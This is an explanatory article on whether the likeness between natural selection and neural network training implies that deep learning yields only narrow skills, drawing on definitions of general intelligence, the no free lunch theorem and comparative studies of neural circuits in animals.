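# Evolved circuits, general intelligence and the analogy between evolution and neural network training

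## Background: natural selection, network training and the argument that joins them

Natural selection makes inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce more common over generations. Engineers use gradient descent to train artificial neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots and image generators. Both processes improve a system through many small changes, and neither requires an understanding of the problem the finished system solves. For example, eyes evolved without anyone working out the optics, and networks learn to recognise faces without a programmer writing the rules.

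Some researchers draw a pessimistic conclusion from this resemblance. They argue that evolution produces brains suited to particular ways of life, so a similar process running on computers should also produce narrow skills.

### How a network is trained

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, after the cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from other neurons by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. As networks grow, they soon have more weights than neurons. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) uses a small demonstration network with 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights, and the language model GPT-2, from 2019, has over 1.5 billion weights.

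The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

The smallest possible case has one connection. The output is the input times the weight. Suppose the input is 2, the correct output is 3, and the weight starts at 0.5. The network then outputs 1. With the squared error as the loss function, the loss is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight:

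$$2 \times (\text{output} - \text{target}) \times \text{input} = 2 \times (-2) \times 2 = -8$$

The slope is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, scaled down by a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.5 - 0.05 \times (-8) = 0.9$$

The network now outputs 1.8 and the loss has dropped to 1.44. A second update raises the weight to 1.14 and lowers the loss to about 0.52. Further updates move the weight toward 1.5, where the error is zero. The steps get smaller because the slope flattens as the weight approaches that value.

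Each update to a network with a billion weights requires a billion slopes, which together form the gradient. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute them efficiently. It works backwards from the error at the output, one layer at a time, reusing each result for the layer before. Suppose the network has two connections in a row, with weights 0.5 and 2, and the same input (2) and target (3). The signal is 1 after the first connection and 2 after the second, so the output is too low by 1 and the slope of the loss at the output is −2. Multiplying this slope by the signal entering the second connection, 1, gives the slope for the second weight, −2. For the first weight, backpropagation multiplies the slope at the output by the second weight, which gives −4, and then by the input, which gives −8.

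Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They were struck that neurons in the middle layers come to represent useful features of the task, even though nobody specifies correct values for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers of an image network may detect edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

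### Natural selection, and its imitation in software

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) takes as its starting point. Individuals in a population differ (variation), those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in their environment (selection), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). When all three conditions hold, the population will change.

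Fitness is an individual's expected reproductive success. The definition uses expected rather than actual success because luck also affects which individuals reproduce. For example, lightning may kill the fastest hare before it breeds. A trait that makes no difference to survival can also spread through a small population by chance. Biologists call this genetic drift, and Arthur, like many others, distinguishes it from selection.

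Selection can be put into numbers as easily as gradient descent. Let $p$ be the share of a population that carries some variant, and $s$ the variant's fitness advantage. In one generation the share grows by

$$\Delta p = \frac{s\,p\,(1-p)}{1+s\,p}$$

If 10% of a finch population has a longer beak, and those finches leave 5% more offspring than the others, their share rises to about 10.4% in the next generation. If the advantage stays the same, their share reaches 90% after some 90 generations. Each change is small and depends only on which finches are leaving more offspring at the time.

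The advantage depends on where the finches live and what they eat. A species' niche is the range of conditions that it lives in and that selection has adapted it to. Bats, for instance, have bodies and brains suited to hunting in the dark by echolocation. An animal moved out of its niche may die.

Arthur uses an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins to show how such small steps can build something complicated. A lock has 23 letter wheels and opens at only one setting. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about $10^{25}$ years on average to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes. Arthur stresses that evolution has no fixed target of this kind, but the example shows how much time a search saves by keeping partial successes.

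Evolutionary algorithms imitate natural selection in software. The programmer chooses a fitness function, which scores each candidate solution. The algorithm makes randomly altered copies of the current candidates, scores them, and keeps or favours the better ones. One family of these algorithms, evolution strategies, can train neural networks. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) call a complete set of weights a genotype and random changes to it mutations. The algorithm scores a population of mutants, averages their mutations so that the better-scoring ones count for more, and shifts the weights in the direction of that average.

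The algorithm can also train the one-weight network. If fitness is the loss with its sign reversed, the starting weight of 0.5 scores −4. A mutant with a weight of 0.6 outputs 1.2 and scores −3.24, while one with a weight of 0.4 outputs 0.8 and scores −4.84. The score therefore rises by 1.6 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of 8 in favour of a larger weight. Gradient descent found the same slope by calculus, and the same learning rate would again take the weight to 0.9. The slopes match this closely only because there is a single weight and the two mutants lie evenly on either side of it. When many weights change at random together, a few mutants give a very noisy estimate of the slope, so the algorithm needs a large population to average out the noise. But it needs only scores, not derivatives, so it also works on systems that calculus cannot handle.

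### Circuits in brains and in networks

A circuit is a group of connected neurons, biological or artificial, that carries out an identifiable computation. The retina contains a well-studied example. It turns light into nerve signals and does considerable image processing before the signals reach the brain. Its wiring is largely fixed and changes much less with experience than the cortex's does.

Other circuits exist for learning, such as the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain that combine what the animal is sensing with what it remembers. Farnworth and Montgomery (2024) describe how they work in *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition*. In the fruit fly, each of the internal neurons (Kenyon cells) receives signals from about six incoming neurons on average and fires only if several of them are active together, so a given smell excites a sparse and quite specific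 set of Kenyon cells. Other neurons mark the smell as good or bad based on past experience, and output neurons carry this evaluation to the rest of the brain.

Evolution has changed this circuit repeatedly. It mainly processes smells in some insects and sights in others, depending on which sense is more informative in the species' niche. In one tribe of tropical American butterflies, the number of mushroom-body neurons has increased about eightfold, which Farnworth and Montgomery connect with the butterflies' habit of returning to remembered places for pollen. Behaviour can also change without a change in wiring. Two closely related fruit-fly species have much the same courtship circuitry, but a chemical signal that excites the central circuit in one inhibits it in the other.

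Neuroscientists also describe circuit motifs, patterns of connection that recur across brain areas and species. In the feed-forward motif, one neuron acts on a second both directly and through other neurons. *Sequential addition of neuronal stem cell temporal cohorts generates a feed-forward circuit*, a study of fruit-fly larvae, lists nematodes, insects and mice among the animals that have this motif.

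The definition is more formal for artificial networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the network's whole computation as a graph, and a circuit as a set of parts of that graph that together produce some behaviour. The parts can be single neurons, but one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they can also be larger components or patterns of activity spread over many neurons. One common test is whether the proposed circuit alone reproduces the behaviour on a set of examples.

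The best-known case in language models is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. It uses two attention heads, components that move information from one place in a text to another. One head records, at each word, which word came just before. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, the circuit makes "Dalloway" a likely continuation the next time "Mrs" appears. Gradient descent produced this circuit during training, without an engineer designing it.

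### Where learning happens in a language model

"Learning" refers to several different things in a language model, and arguments about evolution often go wrong by mixing them up.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase. The model is trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that followed. With the usual loss function, a probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one in two gives 0.69. Over weeks or months, gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss.

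Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces whole answers or actions, and developers reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. The weights change again, usually by gradient descent, but now based on a score for the model's answer or action instead of a correct next word.

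In-context learning is learning from the input without any change to the network's weights. For example, a user might type a few words from an invented language, each followed by its plural, and then one more word without its plural. A capable model will often supply the right ending. It has picked up the rule from the input and does not keep it after the conversation ends. The ability to pick up such rules came from training, but the rule itself need not have appeared in the training data.

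### The argument in three claims

The argument from evolution to narrow AI combines three claims.

1. **Circuits tuned to a niche reveal little about general principles.** Selection shaped each brain circuit for the needs of a particular animal. Studying the circuit therefore tells researchers how that animal copes with its surroundings, and little about how intelligence works in general.
2. **Gradient descent is blind fitting, like evolution.** Blind fitting means improving a system by repeated small corrections, with no model of why the corrections work.
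3. **Deep learning alone will therefore give narrow skill and not flexible intelligence.** "Deep learning alone" means a network trained by gradient descent, with no hand-built symbolic parts and no search or checking outside the network. Flexible intelligence is the ability to learn or solve new kinds of task quickly, including tasks for which the system was neither selected nor trained.

Hasson and colleagues make a claim similar to the one about circuits in their "direct fit" paper. They argue that neuroscientists see elegant design in what mindless optimisation and the structure of the world produce together. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv extend the point about niches to people, describing human intelligence itself as specialised.

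The comparison between gradient descent and evolution has more defenders, but they differ on which part of training corresponds to variation. For Hasson and colleagues it is the variety of the training examples. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) identifies it with the random starting weights, among which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. Arthur finds it in the updates, which are partly random because each uses only a random sample of the data, but concedes that the gradient steers them. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, avoid this question by comparing two ways of training the same network, mutation and gradient descent. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against a version in which an outer algorithm, evolution or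 gradient descent, gradually edits an inner one, the brain or the trained model.

Some of these writers do not go as far as the prediction about deep learning. Hasson and colleagues, for example, think higher cognition must somehow be built on blind fitting.

Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Even if the circuits of flies and mice share deep principles, gradient descent could still be as blind as mutation, and the networks it produces could still be narrow. Gradient descent could also be a far better informed search than evolution and still produce narrow networks, for instance because the training data cover too little of the world. The prediction can also fail when both of the other claims are true, because it follows from them only with the further assumption that a blind process can only produce specialised results, which neither claim establishes.

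## What specialised and general intelligence mean

Whether deep learning will produce only narrow skill depends partly on what counts as narrow. A system is specialised if it performs or learns well on a narrow set of tasks and poorly on others. People who accept this definition can still disagree about whether humans are specialised, because some consider only the tasks people care about and others consider every task a computer could in principle perform. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by which tasks count and by whether the system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them.

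### Four meanings of "general"

The simplest meaning of general intelligence is current breadth, the number of different tasks a system can do now. A pocket calculator has very little and an educated adult has a lot. Breadth is fairly easy to observe, but it poorly predicts how a system will perform on new tasks, because a developer can build it up by adding skills one at a time.

Learnable range is the set of tasks a system could learn with enough time and practice. A newborn baby has almost no current breadth but a very large learnable range.

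Learning efficiency also depends on how much practice the system needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is a bad measure of intelligence because developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by supplying unlimited training data. His example is a table that stores video game situations with a good response to each, and treats any new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table will play the game well but still be unable to do anything else.

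Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

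Chollet also designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a later version, which puts a system into environments it has never seen and compares the number of actions it needs with the number humans need. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, finds that systems with similar scores can differ more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the puzzles may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

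The most demanding meaning is universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward is limited. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

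Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every environment has some weight, and simpler ones have more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

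One of Legg and Hutter's simple environments rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that remembers its last two actions can learn to alternate, so it scores higher than an agent that can't learn this because it only records which action tends to be rewarded after each observation.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. According to Legg and Hutter, changing the language changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. They expect this number to be small for reasonable choices, but a ten-bit change in $K$ changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

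That sensitivity lends some support to the view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) that generality comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions, one for each kind of goal and environment. On this view, any formula for combining them into one number is arbitrary.

### The case that humans are specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". Evolution made people good at what survival required, and people mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. One piece of evidence is Moravec's paradox: walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess, which did not help people survive, turned out to be much easier for computers.

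Goldfeder and colleagues also use chess to question how well humans adapt. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player of all time, but writing a program that plays far better is now not particularly difficult. Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by human standards. Other animals also have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation. The researchers think this is because getting better in one niche often means getting worse in others, so selection tends to favour organisms that closely fit local conditions.

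The chess example is weak evidence that people can learn only a few things, because it shows only that machines can reach a higher level than people. If a machine beat humans at every task, the range of things humans can learn would stay the same.

Chollet has better evidence. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People also solve shape puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four. In both cases, a small change to the problem takes people outside what their brains are suited to.

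Chollet nevertheless reaches the milder conclusion that human intelligence is general "in a limited sense". Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna, but people climb Everest and swim the Channel. Likewise, human minds can learn the piano and linear algebra. Chollet attributes this to evolution selecting for adaptability as well as for particular abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that humans adapt remarkably well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Linear algebra is hard to fit into that range unless the range includes every task that draws on an evolved ability, which would make it very wide.

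### General or universal?

This disagreement became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion". (He separately doubts that training on text alone will lead to human-level intelligence.) Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

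Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but took generality to be about what a system could learn in principle. He regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, with as much memory as it needs. Hassabis also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

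Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their paper two months later. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, but say it would not matter if it were, because people have finite time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither argument settles how general humans are. Hassabis's point about Turing machines is weaker than it seems, because an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and that does not make it a good learner. On the other side, most possible problems have no pattern to find, so failing at them does not show that a mind is narrow.

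The choice of standard also affects the argument from evolution to narrow AI. Measured against the full range of computable tasks, a human, a crow and a chess program are all specialised. Trained networks could be specialised in that sense and still be as flexible as people. The pessimistic prediction is that they will be specialised in the way a chess program is. That prediction does not follow from the claim that evolution made even humans specialised, because the argument would be using "specialised" in two different senses.

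Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to beat humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They reject the word "general" for such a system, but it would have flexible intelligence by any ordinary standard.

### The no free lunch theorem

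Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument, that the no free lunch theorem makes a truly general AI infeasible. The computer scientist David Wolpert published the first theorems of this kind in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a simple version for learning from examples.

Take a finite set $X$ of inputs, and consider every function $f$ that gives each input the value 0 or 1. A learner $A$ sees the values of some inputs, but not all, and predicts the rest. Let $\text{err}(A,f)$ be the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong. Then for every learner,

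$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}} \sum_{f} \text{err}(A,f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Averaged over all possible functions, no learner does better than guessing.

Eight functions assign a 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, written 000, 001 and so on. Suppose the learner sees the first two values and has to predict the third. One rule is to repeat the second value, and another is to reverse it.

| Values seen | Functions still possible | "Repeat" predicts | "Reverse" predicts |
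|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 or 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 010 or 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 100 or 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 110 or 111 | 1 | 0 |

Two functions remain in each row, one with a 0 in third place and one with a 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every rule, including these two, is therefore right for four of the eight functions.

The result follows from giving all eight functions equal weight, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each value. Earlier values therefore give no information about the next one, so all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who described such a world as a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

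The result changes once the world has some structure. Suppose the three inputs are places along a path, and the value at each place shows whether the ground there is wet or dry. If the value changes at most once along the path, 010 and 101 are impossible. If the other six functions are equally likely, "repeat" is right for four of them and "reverse" for two.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) expresses the general point with two lists of numbers, one describing how the learner behaves and the other how likely each problem is. Performance depends on how well the two lists match. Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely in reality, but warns that knowing that some are more likely than others is not enough to choose a learner. For example, if wet and dry places usually alternated, "reverse" would be the better rule.

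Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the weaker conclusion that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This conclusion does not require averaging over all worlds. It implies that every such learner has an inductive bias, meaning it prefers some solutions to others before seeing the data.

But an inductive bias can be broad. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a preference for simple explanations is enough for a learner to perform well on all problems with structure, meaning those whose data can be compressed into a shorter description. This use of simplicity is disputed, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to it.

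The theorem is therefore a poor argument against general AI. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection. Their measure gives simple environments more weight, so a theorem that weights everything equally does not apply to it. Goldfeder and colleagues still list Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument that does not depend on the theorem. When a system with limited energy and computing power takes on more tasks, it has less of both for each one. But Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure and harm it when they compete. The theorem cannot show which effect is stronger for the tasks people care about.

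### Specialised parts and specialised wholes

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it contained specialised parts. They conclude that models that send each query to a particular subset of their weights only seem general.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can be general even if each of its parts is specialised. A logic gate in a computer chip does one fixed operation, such as outputting 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but a computer made of such gates can run a spreadsheet, a game or a weather model. Likewise, a model that sends chemistry questions to one set of weights and legal questions to another can answer both. Researchers also find specialised units in trained networks that were not designed to have them.

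The brain also has specialised parts. For example, some cells in and around the hippocampus evolved for navigating in two dimensions. Chollet suggests that reliance on such mechanisms explains why people are much better at two-dimensional puzzles than at four-dimensional ones. Such specialisation affects what people find easy, but it has not prevented them from learning four-dimensional geometry with the help of algebra. A circuit's fit to a niche is therefore weak evidence about how flexible the whole animal is.

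### Four test cases

IBM's chess engine Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is specialised by all four meanings. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. By their measure, Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a program that simply records which actions have led to reward.

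Chess engines that learn by training are a harder case. Chollet distinguishes the training procedure, which can acquire skills, from the network it produces, whose skill is fixed. A network that only plays chess may come from a procedure that could have learned another game instead. In that case, the network's narrowness isn't evidence that the procedure can produce only narrow networks.

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull grubs out of wood. This looks like an ability tuned to a niche, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think many animal abilities are narrow in this way. But some captive crows have learned to drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach. A crow can learn things its ancestors never needed, although it has much less current breadth than a person.

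An animal's learning efficiency is hard to measure fairly. Experimenters can't explain a task to a crow, so they have to guide it with rewards, and a crow that learns slowly may not have worked out what they want. The sense that a task relies on also matters. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell.

Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper. The paper supplies memory that the brain lacks, which brings the person closer to Hassabis's Turing machine, though many calculations would still take longer than a lifetime. Chollet agrees that outside aids make people more general, but considers the gain incremental and still far from universality. The disagreement about human generality is therefore partly about whether the paper counts as part of the system.

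Leading language models now write software, prove theorems and translate between languages, so they have a broader range than any one person in many kinds of intellectual work. They can also make mistakes that few people would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this uneven profile "strange intelligence". They warn against judging it by a single task, because neither an odd failure nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

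Learning is harder to judge. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was still missing. In-context learning only partly fills that gap, because the model does not keep what it learns.

How efficiently a language model learns depends on whether pretraining counts as practice or as prior knowledge, like what humans inherit from evolution. If it counts as practice, the model is a very inefficient learner, because it needs far more text than any person could read. If it counts as prior knowledge, only the examples in the input are practice, and the same model can look very efficient. Under Chollet's rules, this second comparison is unfair, because the model starts with far more knowledge than a person does, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how well it learns.

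## Whether circuits evolved for a niche reveal general principles

Neuroscientists have mapped some circuits neuron by neuron, and AI researchers would like to find rules in them that apply to any intelligent system. The argument that they will find few such rules has three premises:

1. Selection favours whatever raises fitness in a species' niche, whether or not the solution is elegant or useful elsewhere.
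2. Many different circuits can do the same job.
3. A species' ancestry and body determine which of those circuits it has.

If all three are true, the details of a circuit mostly reflect the history and habits of one lineage.

Some circuits clearly fit a niche. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes two species of deer mouse. One lives among dense vegetation and runs from threats, and a midbrain region called the dorsal periaqueductal gray controls its escape. The other lives on open sand dunes and tends to freeze, which may be safer where there is nowhere to hide. The same region does not control escape in that species. A researcher who studied only the first species could easily mistake the region for a general escape centre.

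Researchers made a mistake of this kind with fruit flies. In one species, they linked a heat-sensing receptor to a circuit that seemed to serve only to avoid high temperatures. When researchers examined other species, they found that the circuit's structure and the temperatures it responds to had shifted to suit each species' preferred climate.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely a circuit's properties must be set for it to work. They simulated the lobster's pyloric circuit, which rhythmically moves part of the stomach. Three groups of neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order that repeats about every 1.5 seconds.

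The simulation used one model neuron for each group: a pacemaker and two followers, called LP and PY. Prinz and colleagues chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Seven connections linked the neurons. Four of these could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. The researchers simulated every combination:

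$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{connections}} = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

They then counted the circuits that met increasingly strict requirements.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 (20%) |
| 15 features of the rhythm within the range found in 99 lobsters | 452,516 (2.2%) |
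| All 15 features also within 10% of one chosen rhythm | 534 for a fast rhythm, 633 for a medium one, 207 for a slow one |

The 452,516 circuits with a realistic rhythm included all 150 combinations of neurons, and across them six of the seven connections took every strength tested, including zero. Precise measurements of one of these circuits would therefore include many values that could have been quite different without affecting the rhythm. Experiments have also found that some electrical properties of the same identified neuron vary severalfold between animals.

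But almost 98% of the circuits failed to produce a realistic rhythm. In some, a neuron stayed silent or fired continuously, and in others the bursts came in the wrong order. In the successful circuits, the connection from LP to PY was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters, and the speed of the rhythm depended largely on the pacemaker. These two features are more likely to be the same in different lobsters than the strength of any other connection.

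Later simulations also found that some properties of a circuit can vary more freely than others. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* collected artificially evolved pyloric circuits with closely matching rhythms and found that 7 of the 15 adjustable properties still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* examined 100 versions of the circuit and found that the rhythm tolerates changes to the connections between neurons better than changes to the neurons themselves.

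Prinz and colleagues varied the strengths within a single wiring diagram, so their result is much weaker evidence about whether a different design would work. They also tested the circuits under only one set of conditions. Real pyloric circuits produce many other patterns when chemical signals alter them, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring this flexibility might rule out more of the model circuits. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, ask more broadly whether a database of simulations is a suitable way to find out how real circuits are built.

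### How owls and mammals locate sounds

Barn owls and mammals both locate a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure this difference. In his model, nerve fibres carry signals from both ears to a row of neurons, with a different delay for each neuron. A neuron fires most when the two signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the most active neuron is the one whose signal from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer to arrive than its signal from the right. The position of that neuron in the row indicates the direction of the sound.

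The barn owl's brainstem contains a circuit much like this. Small mammals such as gerbils seem to use a different method. Many of their neurons respond best to time differences near or above the largest that the animal's head can produce, so these neurons cannot form a map with one neuron for each direction. The brain could instead compare the overall activity of two groups of neurons, one on each side. Precisely timed inhibition seems to help tune these neurons, although researchers disagree about how much.

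Ancestry probably accounts for part of this difference. Eardrums evolved separately in the lineages that led to birds and to mammals, so each lineage had to adapt its brainstem to airborne sound independently. Head size and the pitch of the sounds also matter because they affect which method is more accurate. The comparison therefore supports the claim that history and anatomy influence which circuit a species has. But the two circuits also share a more abstract feature, since both contain neurons sensitive to the relative timing of signals from the two ears.

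### Motion detection in flies and mammals

The case for general principles is stronger in vision. A single light receptor cannot detect the direction of motion, because it responds only to changes in brightness in its own small patch of the scene. *Visual Circuits for Direction Selectivity* (Mauss, Vlasits and colleagues, 2017) describes two simple models of how a circuit could detect it. Both delay the signal from one receptor and compare it with the signal from a neighbour.

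Suppose a spot of light takes 50 milliseconds to move between receptors A and B, and the circuit delays A's signal by the same amount. When the spot moves from A to B, both signals reach the next neuron together. When it moves from B to A, they arrive 100 milliseconds apart. In one model, signals that arrive together strengthen each other, so the neuron responds to motion from A to B. In the other, the delayed signal is inhibitory and cancels B's signal when they coincide, so the neuron responds to motion from B to A.

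Flies and mammals detect motion in similar ways, although their lineages separated about 550 million years ago. Borst and Helmstaedter (2015) list three shared features in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*. Both process brightening and darkening in separate channels. Each channel combines signals with different time courses, as models of motion detection require. The channels then join to produce four groups of neurons, one each for upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion.

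The circuits differ after that point. According to the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*, the fly's motion signals cover a large part of its field of view and go to neurons that can change its course through the wing muscles. The mouse's signals cover a small area and go to higher brain regions, which combine them with other information.

Borst assumes that the shared circuit is the best possible way for neurons to compute the direction of motion, because it needs the fewest cells and the least energy. That would make it a general principle of motion vision. But the common ancestor of flies and mice may already have had the circuit. In that case the two animals give us only one independent example of it, and the circuit may have lasted partly because it was hard to change.

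Details of the circuit differ even among mammals. Mice and rabbits both have starburst amacrine cells, retinal neurons whose branches respond best to motion outward from the cell body. In mice, excitatory inputs attach everywhere except the outer part of each branch, while in rabbits they attach along its whole length. Mauss and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which both arrangements detected direction. The difference may be an adaptation to eye size, which affects how fast images move across the retina. Where the inputs attach therefore depends on the species, but mice, rabbits and flies all compare signals over time.

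### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

Motion detection is a small part of intelligence. Birds and mammals offer a more relevant comparison, because both include species that reason and solve problems, and their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. In mammals, much of this ability depends on the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Crows make tools and ravens plan ahead, but birds have no such sheet. Instead, they have a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), which looks like a set of unlayered clumps. The neocortex and the DVR are both part of the pallium, a region found in all vertebrate brains.

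Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes a long dispute about the origin of brain circuits in birds and mammals. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten found that circuits in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) of birds resembled those in the mammalian neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later, Luis Puelles found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, which led him to conclude that they had evolved independently.

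Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 provided new evidence. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tracked developing neurons in chickens, geckos and mice. The finished circuits were similar, but their neurons had formed at different times and in different brain regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), the researcher Marco Grillo compares the result to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop differently. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, who mapped the cell types of the bird pallium, found that similar circuits in birds and mammals consist of different types of neuron.

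These findings support the premise that a job can be done in many ways, but only for cell types and development. They count against it for circuits, because two lineages that started from different parts of the embryo ended up with similar connection patterns.

Crows and monkeys also seem to keep things in mind in similar ways. In one experiment, crows looked at coloured squares and, after a delay, indicated which square had changed. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, compare neural activity during such tasks in crows and primates. In both, neurons excite one another in loops, aided by the same kind of receptor, which keeps information available after the stimulus has gone. Gogola and colleagues suggest such shared mechanisms may be "algorithms of intelligence".

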